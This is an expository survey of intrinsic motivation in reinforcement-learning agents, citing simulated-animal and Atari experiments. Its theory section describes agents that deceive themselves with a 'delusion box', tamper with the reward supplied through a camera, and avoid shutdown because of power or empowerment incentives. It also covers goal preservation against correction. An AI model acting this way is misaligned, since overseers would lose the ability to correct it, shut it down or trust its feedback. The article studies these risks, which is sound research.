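The second experiment put food in boxes. The animal had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalized a hungry animal slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than in other situations (−0.05). The animal therefore practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps without any gain in fitness, and was ready when the food appeared. Animals with a reward based only on fitness still had to learn to use the boxes.

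The animal's drive was to open boxes, which is much narrower than curiosity, even though the first half of that life looks like play. The drive came from a search through 54,000 reward functions, scored on lives in which boxes eventually held food. It would have been useless in a world where food grew on trees instead. It would hardly count as an intrinsic reward under the stricter definition, which rules out prior knowledge of the agent's tasks.

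Another detail of the food-and-water experiment weakens the case for a drive. The simplest reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues presume this was because it had no negative values. If an agent's estimates all start near zero and it receives a small penalty on each step, it comes to expect less from the actions it has tried, so it tries others. A small penalty per step can therefore produce exploration without any measure of novelty.

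### Which limits make a separate reward useful

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limits directly. Their simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. They compared a reward only for eating worms with one that could also reward actions the bird had not taken recently.

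A bird that could not plan ahead acted at random under either reward. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and the extra reward did not help it. For birds with planning depths in between, the extra reward helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

In the next experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it. It also had no memory of where it had just looked.

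| The bird | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | about 170 |
| Has a reward for worms alone | about 116,000 |
| Has the best reward found, mostly for actions not taken recently | about 13 |
| Keeps track of where it has already looked | about 9 |

The bird did far worse when rewarded only for worms than a bird that moved at random. The best reward made up for most of what it lacked, but giving it a memory worked even better.

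Sometimes the most useful drive made the agent avoid places it could not predict. In a third experiment, the grid had a dark room covering two squares that the bird could not tell apart. A bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its faulty model of the world predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, so that the bird would learn about its surroundings, and a heavy penalty for places where its predictions kept failing. With this reward, the bird bypassed the room and did almost as well as the best comparison agent. A reward for prediction error would have encouraged it to go in.

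These results support giving some limited agents a separate reward, but they don't show that the reward has to be curiosity. Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. The bird that planned eight steps ahead fits that conjecture.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that every real agent has limits, and that the original method of trying every reward in a set does not scale. Designers have limits too. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers the case where the agent's reward differs from what the designer wants because the designer made a mistake. A gap between reward and fitness may therefore either help the agent or be an error.

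### The planner that needs no curiosity

The main argument against a separate drive starts from an agent with no limits on computation. An ideal Bayesian planner assigns a prior probability to every world it might be in and updates those probabilities as it acts. When it compares plans, it accounts for what it would learn from each and how it would use that knowledge later. It values information because information can raise the reward it expects from its task.

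*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there reliably gives a reward of 21 per step. Walking to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and the bush has a 10% chance of being a better source of food. Suppose that a good bush gives 40 per step and a bad one nothing, and that walking back also gives −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the weed is worth 2,100. Trying the bush, and returning if it is bad, is worth about 2,220, so the caterpillar should go. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 210 and trying the bush about 165, so it should stay.

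The caterpillar has no taste for novelty in either case. It explores only when the chance of a lifetime of better meals justifies the walk. If the planner knew that the reward was behind the last of the ten doors and that the buttons never changed, it would need at most 11 attempts, like the robot with an intrinsic reward.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of the planner's position into two parts:

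$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

V\* is the reward the planner can expect from physical state s, h is everything it has experienced, and h<sub>0</sub> is its history at the start, before it has learned anything. The value of opportunity is the reward it could expect from s with only h<sub>0</sub>, and the value of information is what its experience adds to that. Watching random television may teach the planner which pictures appeared, but if that never helps it earn reward, the value of the information is zero. The planner therefore avoids the noisy-TV problem without a special filter.

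The paper also proves that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the planner's best strategy unchanged only if it has this form:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Here φ is any score of the agent's history, such as the number of different places visited. Over a lifetime, bonuses of this form cancel out, except for a constant that the agent cannot affect. For any other kind of bonus, there is some problem in which maximizing reward plus bonus is not the best way to do the task. An intrinsic reward therefore cannot improve an ideal planner's performance and may worsen it.

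A bonus that makes no difference to an ideal planner can still help an ordinary learner. Lidayan and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The agent tried more levers with a bonus of the safe form, based on the number of different levers tried, than it did without the bonus, and it still settled on the lever that gave the reward.

### What the ideal costs

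The planner has to consider every history that might follow from its actions. If it has two actions and each can have two results, every step multiplies the number of histories by four. After ten steps there are over a million, and after twenty over a trillion. Some problems, such as the ten doors, have structure that allows shortcuts, but a robot with a camera and dozens of joints cannot list all its possible futures.

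An intrinsic reward can replace this calculation with one that takes less computation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that rewards for novelty are popular because common learning algorithms do not account for the value of information. According to Sorg and colleagues, Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus inversely proportional to the number of visits lets an agent catch up with the Bayesian planner in time that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the problem.

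Kolter and Ng also show that a bonus shrinking this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal learning. The two results are compatible because they use different standards. The first is about matching the Bayesian planner, and the second is about ending up with nearly the best policy for the world the agent is actually in. The planner itself can fall short of the second standard. For example, the caterpillar with a discount factor of 0.9 never visits the bush, even in the one world in ten where the bush is better.

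How well the ideal planner does also depends on its prior. If the prior rules out any reward behind the tenth door, the planner will never try the buttons. Someone who wants a robot to discover things with no foreseeable use will not get that from a planner rewarded only for fetching mugs. They could reward discovery as well, but discovery would then be part of the goal and no longer just a means of fetching mugs.

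### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose the much broader hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. The Bayesian planner investigates its surroundings for the reward it expects to gain, which shows how the hypothesis could work for curiosity.

One difficulty for the hypothesis is that a real agent may be unable to learn the policy that would maximise its reward. Testing the buttons systematically would earn more reward than pressing them at random, but an agent that has never reached the tenth door cannot learn this from its reward. If "reward" means only the designer's measure of success, it is not enough for every learner, as the bird that ate one worm in 116,000 steps shows. The hypothesis is compatible with the bird if the designer may choose any reward, including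 one for novelty, but then it no longer counts against a separate drive. On this second reading, *Reward is enough* fits easily with the work on optimal rewards, and Satinder Singh is an author of both.

A reward may also fail to express what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out assumptions under which preferring one policy to another amounts to preferring more total reward, including when the designer observes things that the agent does not. If a designer's preferences do not meet these assumptions, there may be no reward that captures them, in which case even a perfect maximiser would not do quite what the designer wanted.

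### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, puts curiosity and the task into a single quantity. The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, with high probability for those it prefers. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write this quantity, assuming that the agent draws accurate conclusions from what it sees, as

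$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde{p}(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(x \mid o)\,\|\,Q(x \mid \pi)\big)\Big]$$

where π is the plan, o is a future observation, p̃(o) is the probability that expresses how much the agent prefers it, and x is the hidden state of the world. Q is the agent's belief about x, before or after the observation. The first term is low when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second subtracts the expected information gain, so a plan that teaches the agent more has a lower G.

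Suppose the kitchen robot knows that the mugs are in one of two cupboards, with equal probability. It could open the left cupboard and learn where the mugs are, take a mug from the table, or press a button on a dispenser that randomly produces a mug half the time. The table gives G in bits for a robot that strongly prefers to see a mug (p̃ = 90%) and for one that mildly prefers it (p̃ = 60%).

| Plan | Strong preference | Mild preference |
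|---|---|---|
| Take the mug from the table | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Open the left cupboard | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Press the dispenser button | 1.74 | 1.03 |

Both robots prefer opening the cupboard to pressing the button, because the chance of a mug is the same and opening the cupboard is informative. But the robot with the strong preference takes the mug from the table, while the other leaves it there and looks in the cupboard. Active inference has no separate β to weight curiosity against the task, but the strength of the preferences has much the same effect, and the designer has to choose that too.

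The information term also differs from the Bayesian planner's value of information. One bit of information about the hidden state lowers G by the same amount whether or not the robot will ever use it, whereas in the Bayesian planner information has value only if it could lead to more reward.

Supporters of active inference argue that curiosity follows from a more basic principle, that living things must keep their surprisal low. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of what they observe. On this view, living things keep it low by minimising variational free energy, which is never less than the surprisal. An agent that plans must then minimise future free energy, and the information term appears without anyone having to add it.

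Millidge and colleagues dispute that expected free energy is the natural extension of variational free energy to the future. They say such an extension must still measure the gap between the agent's conclusions and its model of the world, and must never be less than the expected surprisal. They derive a quantity that meets both conditions, the free energy of the future, and find that its information term has the opposite sign to the one in expected free energy. An agent that minimised it would try to get what it prefers while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so in their account the agent is curious because the definition subtracts that gain.

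Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states as a corollary that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. Millidge and colleagues find that it is normally a lower bound, so reducing it can move it further from the surprisal it is meant to limit. However, they work in discrete time and acknowledge that the original continuous-time theory may contain a justification that theirs lacks. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) still discusses how to define expected free energy.

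The critics propose another quantity, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which keeps the information term and, they argue, has a clearer justification. They object to the claim that curiosity has to follow from minimising free energy, but not to using expected free energy in practice. On the discrete-time theory, they make a good case.

### Efficient learning and final goals

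All these results assume a standard of success. The simulated animals have a fitness measure, the Bayesian planner has a task reward, and the active-inference agent has preferred observations. The results therefore bear on the first meaning of "needed", whether an agent without an intrinsic reward will learn too slowly or not at all. An extra reward can make a very large difference for limited agents, but even they don't strictly need one, since the forgetful bird would have done better with a memory.

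The theory explains less about agents that must find their own tasks. The animal with the boxes is the closest example, because it spent half its life practising a skill that did not yet benefit it. But the animal did not choose boxes over other things worth learning, because the search for a good reward had already made that choice. These results do not explain how an agent would acquire a final goal, or show that it would need curiosity to have one.

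The third meaning makes motivation part of the definition of autonomy, so no theorem about learning bears on it.

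## Theory: what could go wrong with agents that seek novelty, knowledge or options

An intrinsic reward that helps a robot find its first mug sometimes remains after the robot can fetch mugs reliably. It then competes with the task reward, and the policy that earns the most total reward may do the task badly.

### Bonuses that change the task

Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for each mug and needs ten steps to fetch one, so it can get at most 0.1 per step from mugs. The screen of random digits gives it an average prediction error of 8.25 per look, which adds about 0.41 per step when β is 0.05. The best policy for the combined reward is to stare at the screen and never fetch another mug, and a better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner.

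In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. It has the same form as the safe bonus for the Bayesian planner, F<sub>t</sub> = γΦ(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>), except that the potential Φ scores only the current state s, for instance by closeness to the mugs, and not the whole history. Adding up the bonuses over N steps shows why they cancel:

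$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The agent cannot change where it started, so if the potential is zero whenever the task ends, the total bonus is the same for every policy and cannot make a worse policy look better. A robot that walks back and forth in front of the mugs loses on each retreat the bonus it gained on the approach.

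Most curiosity bonuses lack this form. The agent gets a bonus each time it looks at the screen, and no later penalty cancels it. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that intrinsic rewards often unintentionally change which policies are optimal. The original shaping method did not apply to many of these rewards, because they are trained functions and depend on much more than the current state.

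Forbes and colleagues therefore convert the bonus into a safe form. As described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated at the last step of an episode. Ignoring discounting, a robot that has earned 20 from the screen during the day loses 20 at closing time. In two small simulated worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, Forbes and colleagues found that the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

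This works well for tasks that come in episodes, but a household robot that runs for years may never reach the end of one. The guarantee in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also covers only an agent that has already converged to an optimal policy, so a robot that is still learning could watch the screen for a long time first. Another remedy is a bonus that fades, as one based on visit counts does in a small world. The robot then explores too much for a while, but its long-run incentives return to the task.

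### The delusion box

A curious agent might also obtain its reward by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using variants of AIXI, a version of the ideal Bayesian planner that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. No computer could run AIXI, but studying an agent with unlimited computation rules out poor planning as the cause of its failures.

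Ring and Orseau compare four agents, each with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they arrive. At each step the agent sends one instruction to the world and another to the box, and the world receives only the first. The kitchen robot would have such a box if it could hold pictures it chose in front of its camera.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
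|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
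| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out, weighted by their prior probability | Does not use it consistently |

The first agent must be fairly sure the box exists, because it gives up honest reward to use it. If it earns 0.5 per step honestly, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because the value of success halves with every step of delay. If it could fetch a mug in ten steps or show itself a mug in one, it would try the box once it was more than about 0.2% sure.

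The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it already knows what it told the box to display. The display cannot rule out any possibility about the real kitchen, so the agent has to let the real observations through to learn more.

Ring and Orseau present these claims as "arguments", not full proofs. The one about the knowledge seeker applies only to an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard agrees that the arguments are incomplete as proofs, and objects that the knowledge seeker's objective is too specialised for the variety of agents people want to build. He proposes computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A robot that knows it is holding up a picture of a mug would then count no mugs. Agents with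 other goals could therefore also avoid fooling themselves, as the knowledge seeker does, provided that their models are accurate.

Some kinds of curiosity are also vulnerable to self-deception. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker looks for observations it cannot predict. This works in a deterministic world, but in a random one the agent is drawn to noise, as in the noisy TV problem. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this on a grid with a source of noise next to the agent's starting square. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the noise, while an agent that seeks information gain ignores it.

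*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined the agent that passes this test. The paper shows that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead to traps it cannot escape.

Knowledge seeking also bears on whether autonomy needs a drive. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes the knowledge seeker as "a completely autonomous agent that does not require a teacher", whereas AIXI depends on someone to supply its reward. The knowledge seeker is more independent, but it has no purpose other than learning. It will dismantle the dishwasher if it would learn more that way than by leaving it alone. Avoiding traps preserves its opportunities to learn, but this may not require keeping the dishwasher in working order.

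Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. An agent that has set its own reward to 1 then receives the maximum reward if and only if its code survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. The proof covers only this special case and an agent that already understands its environment, but it shows how self-deception can make an agent protect itself even though nobody rewarded it for surviving.

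### Exploring until something breaks

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption and study agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. The strong form of this guarantee requires that, in any computable environment, the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from the situation it is in by then.

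They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. Suppose the kitchen robot has this guarantee and keeps coming across the cellar stairs. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose the robot tries the stairs 20 times and then never again.
2. Some computable world is just like the robot's own until the 21st try, but gives the maximum reward forever after it.
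3. The robot would behave in the same way in that world, since nothing it has observed could tell the two apart. It would therefore never find the reward and would fall short of the best possible forever.
4. The guarantee covers that world too, so the robot cannot stop at 20 tries, or at any other number.

The robot must therefore try the stairs infinitely often. If each try has a 1% chance of wrecking it, its chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue. The robot eventually either destroys itself or loses the opportunity to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem holds for any event the robot could cause, so it covers injuring a person as well as falling downstairs.

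One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, whereas an agent with the guarantee would have to jump to settle it.

The obvious response is to use an agent without this guarantee, such as AIXI, which may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5. The other earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the value of the agent's plan from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and fails, any further try is worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so it should stop. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable. In *Curiosity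 Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum discussion of the result, one participant suggests comparing agents with the best of a limited class of strategies instead of the best of all strategies.

The theorem therefore shows a problem with a standard of performance, not with curiosity in general. It still matters for curious agents, because two of the three leading agents that meet the standard explore by seeking information gain. A designer who wanted an agent to test every possibility, however unlikely, would run into the same problem.

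Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor, who might be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

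Mentee thus has a measure of curiosity but is not free to act on it. The proof assumes an idealised Bayesian agent that considers the mentor's actual policy possible. In practice the mentor also has to be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues say that letting the mentor veto risky actions would be better where the mentor can recognise them. But they prefer handing control to the mentor, because people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if they saw it.

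### Interfering with the reward

A person can reward the kitchen robot for a tidy room by typing a score into a tablet that the robot reads with its camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to interfere with how the reward is provided. Their central claim is that the agent cannot determine from any observation whether its goal is the tidy room or the arrival of the score.

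*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent reads the number through a camera. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. If the agent has no strong prior belief about which of them matters, it should consider both possible and, if a test takes little effort, put paper showing a different number in front of the camera. It will then remember receiving the number on the paper, and from then on it tries to control what the camera records.

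The kitchen robot can run the test while giving up very little reward. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step for tidying and believes there is a 50% chance that only the camera's reading matters. If that hypothesis is false, the robot loses at most 0.6 by showing the camera a 1. If it is true, the robot can earn an extra 0.4 on every later step, which adds up to almost 40 with a discount factor of 0.99.

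The article then argues that the agent would never be finished, because more energy could always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids or interfering humans. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth. This last step requires two much larger assumptions, that the agent could gain that much power and that it would beat humans in a direct contest. An agent could cover its camera without being able to do either.

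In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes an earlier premise. He argues that in most reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not want reward. A robot rewarded for tidying may simply have learned to tidy. If it has never covered its camera, no reward has strengthened any tendency to do so. If it can foresee that covering the camera would change its habits, it may avoid doing so to keep tidying.

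Each argument can be right about a different kind of machine. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is close to the agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse. Turner's argument fits a network whose behaviour was shaped by past rewards. Intrinsic reward weakens his reassurance, because an agent that earns a bonus for novelty is more likely to try covering the camera during training. If that raises its score, training will reinforce the behaviour.

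Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including imitating people, planning over only a short time, and avoiding risk, and state their main concerns about each. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. If the robot considers rewriting its reward function so that dirty pans score 1, its current function gives a low score to a kitchen full of dirty pans, so the robot has no reason to make the change. This deals with tampering with the reward function, but it does not by itself stop the robot from covering the camera and giving an unaltered function false information.

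### Power as a means

Turner and his colleagues also proved a theorem about power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which examines what optimal agents have in common if nobody specifies what they want. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from that state across many possible reward functions.

Suppose the kitchen robot can end up in any of four lasting states, one with the robot off and three with it on. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Switching off gives an average reward of 1/2. Staying on lets the robot choose the best of three states, which gives an average of 3/4.

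The theorem relies on symmetry. If being off is best under a reward function, swapping the off state's reward with that of any of the other three states makes staying on best. Each reward function that favours switching off therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three-quarters of cases. Turner and colleagues generalise this to many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

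An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a small example in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going northeast is more likely to be optimal. The theorem is therefore not true merely by definition.

The theorem also does not directly address which reward functions designers choose or what training produces. A designer might pick one of the functions that favour switching off, and every real agent falls well short of optimal. Turner's essay on reward adds that a trained agent may not be maximising its reward function at all. The result is best read as showing that optimal planners are not indifferent to shutdown by default, and that a designer who wants indifference has to arrange for it.

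### Power as an end

In Turner's setting, power is an instrumental goal. An agent stays on because that helps it get something else, and once it has that, it may no longer need its options. Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment removes this limit, and if that is its only reward, keeping options open becomes its final goal.

Even a small empowerment bonus can make the robot resist being switched off. Suppose its empowerment is always 4 bits while it is on, because it can reach 16 distinguishable states, and 0 bits while it is off, because it can reach only its present state. With β at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, staying on earns a bonus of 0.4 per step, or 40 in total after discounting. The robot would therefore allow the shutdown only if doing so earned more than 40 mugs' worth of reward.

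The horizon limits how ambitious such a robot would be. If its measure counts only what it can do in the next four steps, it will value room to move but not money. A longer horizon gives it more reasons to acquire things, including influence over people. Empowerment also differs from power in Turner's sense because it counts distinguishable outcomes, whether or not any of them is worth having.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested using the same measure, empowerment, to protect people. Their 2017 paper, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, combines the robot's empowerment with that of a human partner and with the human's influence over the robot. If a person in the kitchen can reach eight distinguishable states, they have 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot blocks the door and leaves them two, their empowerment falls to 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to move.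 Because the human's influence over the robot also counts, the robot has some reason to remain responsive to them, though this may conflict with increasing its own empowerment.

Yuqing Du and colleagues applied the idea to assistance in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). An assistant usually has to guess what a person is trying to do. Theirs tries to increase the person's ability to control the environment, so a wrong guess about the goal matters less. Computing empowerment was too slow in continuous worlds, so they used a substitute that was faster to compute and tested it with people steering a simulated craft.

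Human empowerment is much better to reward than the robot's own, but it can still differ from what people want. The keypad that controls the screen would give a person 3.3 bits too, even if they don't want to display digits, so a robot could raise its score by filling the house with keypads. People also sometimes want fewer options, as when someone locks chocolate in a box until Saturday. A robot that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to open the box. And if two people share a kitchen, giving one of them control over the thermostat may take it from the other. The measure alone does not determine whose options should count for more.

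### Whether a final goal lasts

An agent that judges every change by its current reward function will not corrupt that function for an easy score. For the same reason, it may resist people who want to correct it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues more generally that rational agents protect their final goals. A rational agent judges each action by its final goal, and adopting a different goal would make it less likely to achieve the current one. It has no higher goal that could justify the change, so it keeps its current goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as when others can see an agent's goals and would treat it better if it changed them.

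In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into paper clips. The same argument is a reason to hope that a machine given the goal of serving humanity would never abandon it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects both the fear and the hope. He claims that a general artificial intelligence may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world. In his view, this would be autonomy in the philosophical sense of giving oneself the law.

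Totschnig argues first that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. He takes an example from Steve Petersen and asks whether something still counts as a paper clip once the machine making it has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. If the machine decides that it doesn't, it will stop before it converts everything. Precise technical terms do not remove the difficulty, because their meaning rests on theories that could turn out to be wrong. The metre, for instance, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second. A machine with a goal about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released in burning, would have to decide what its instructions meant when it learned that phlogiston does not exist.

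Totschnig's second argument is that a general intelligence would also understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised, and he thinks this would lead it to revise its original goal. He calls this argument incontrovertible.

The first argument is stronger. Bostrom himself accepts that a machine's worldview might change so much that it had to reinterpret its goal. The second argument also assumes that an agent which sees no justification for its goal will stop pursuing it. But a chess program that understood that winning had no ultimate value could go on playing chess. Knowing what a reason is does not guarantee being moved by one, and philosophers disagree about whether even humans are necessarily moved by the reasons they recognize.

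Seth Herd and colleagues had already pointed out in the 2018 chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that learning may change how an agent understands its goal. Such change is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which is about what an agent would choose. A robot told to keep the kitchen tidy might refuse to have that goal replaced, while thousands of new examples gradually changed what it classified as tidy. It might not notice, because it would check for drift using its current concept of tidiness.

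Totschnig counts this sort of reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes". If he is right, an agent can become autonomous without curiosity, as long as it has a general understanding of the world that keeps developing. But an agent whose goal changes as a side effect of learning has not chosen the new goal, and on Frankfurt's account of authenticity it would also have to want to be moved by that goal.

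Agents with intrinsic motivation may be especially prone to drift, since rewarding them for learning encourages them to keep changing how they represent the world. An autotelic agent often defines its goals and tests for success in terms of features it has learned. If those features change, a robot's goal of "drawer open" can change meaning even though nobody has edited it. Freezing the features would prevent this, but the robot could not set itself goals about anything those features leave out.

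## Experiments with curious agents in games and robots

Video games make it easy to test whether a drive to explore helps an agent learn. Games have a built-in score, so researchers can compare an agent trained on the score alone with one trained on the score plus an intrinsic reward. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2020, and some of their methods are still in use. In 2026, general AI models with no known curiosity bonus learned to explore unfamiliar games better than most people do, which changes what researchers can conclude from the older results about whether agents need intrinsic rewards.

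### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* became the test

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game for the Atari console, the player climbs, jumps and collects keys in an underground maze full of deadly traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a player who makes no mistakes can go hundreds of steps without scoring. Burda and colleagues report in their work on random network distillation that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million. An agent that learns only from its score therefore gets very little feedback.

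When Bellemare and colleagues studied the game in 2016, most published agents averaged close to zero on it. A good score was hard to explain by anything except exploration, so the game became the standard test of it. That reasoning is now slightly weaker, because by 2018 agents with no special method of exploring could reliably reach about 2,500 points. Part of any high score may therefore reflect better learning algorithms.

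Curiosity bonuses already had a mixed record on other games. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), agents with a bonus for prediction error learned significantly faster across 14 Atari games than an agent that explored by making occasional random moves. On *Q\*bert*, however, the bonus lowered the score. The game changed so abruptly that the agent's predictor could not keep up, so almost every state earned the same high bonus, which gave the agent no direction.

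### What the bonuses scored

Bellemare and colleagues trained agents on five hard games with and without a pseudo-count bonus, which gives a larger reward for images unlike those the agent has already seen. After 50 million frames, about ten days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, the agent with the bonus could consistently get through 15 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the agent without it never saw most of them. In one run, the agent with the bonus was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than any earlier published agent.

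The researchers also tried a simpler way to encourage exploration, starting the agent with optimistic estimates of the value of its actions. This helped in *Freeway*, but elsewhere it did about as well as ordinary training. A comparable trick, a small penalty on each step, was enough for the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues but too weak in a game with this many possible screens.

For two years, other researchers matched the pseudo-count result but beat it only when they used human demonstrations. Burda and colleagues then introduced random network distillation, which rewards an agent for finding images that a second network has not yet learned to process. They ran most of their experiments for 1.97 billion frames, over a year of continuous play, spread across 128 copies of each game. The table shows average final scores for an agent trained on points alone, one with a bonus for failing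 to predict what comes next, and one with random network distillation.

| Game | Points alone | Prediction-error bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
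| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation more than tripled the agent's score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising it above the average human's. In *Venture* and *Private Eye*, the method led the agent to points it rarely found otherwise. The method made little difference in the other three games.

The prediction-error agent did worse on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the agent with no bonus because it ran into an unintended version of the noisy-TV problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, the researchers had the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random. An agent near the edge of a room therefore could not know whether one more step would carry it into the next room. The curious agent settled into going back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions would never improve.

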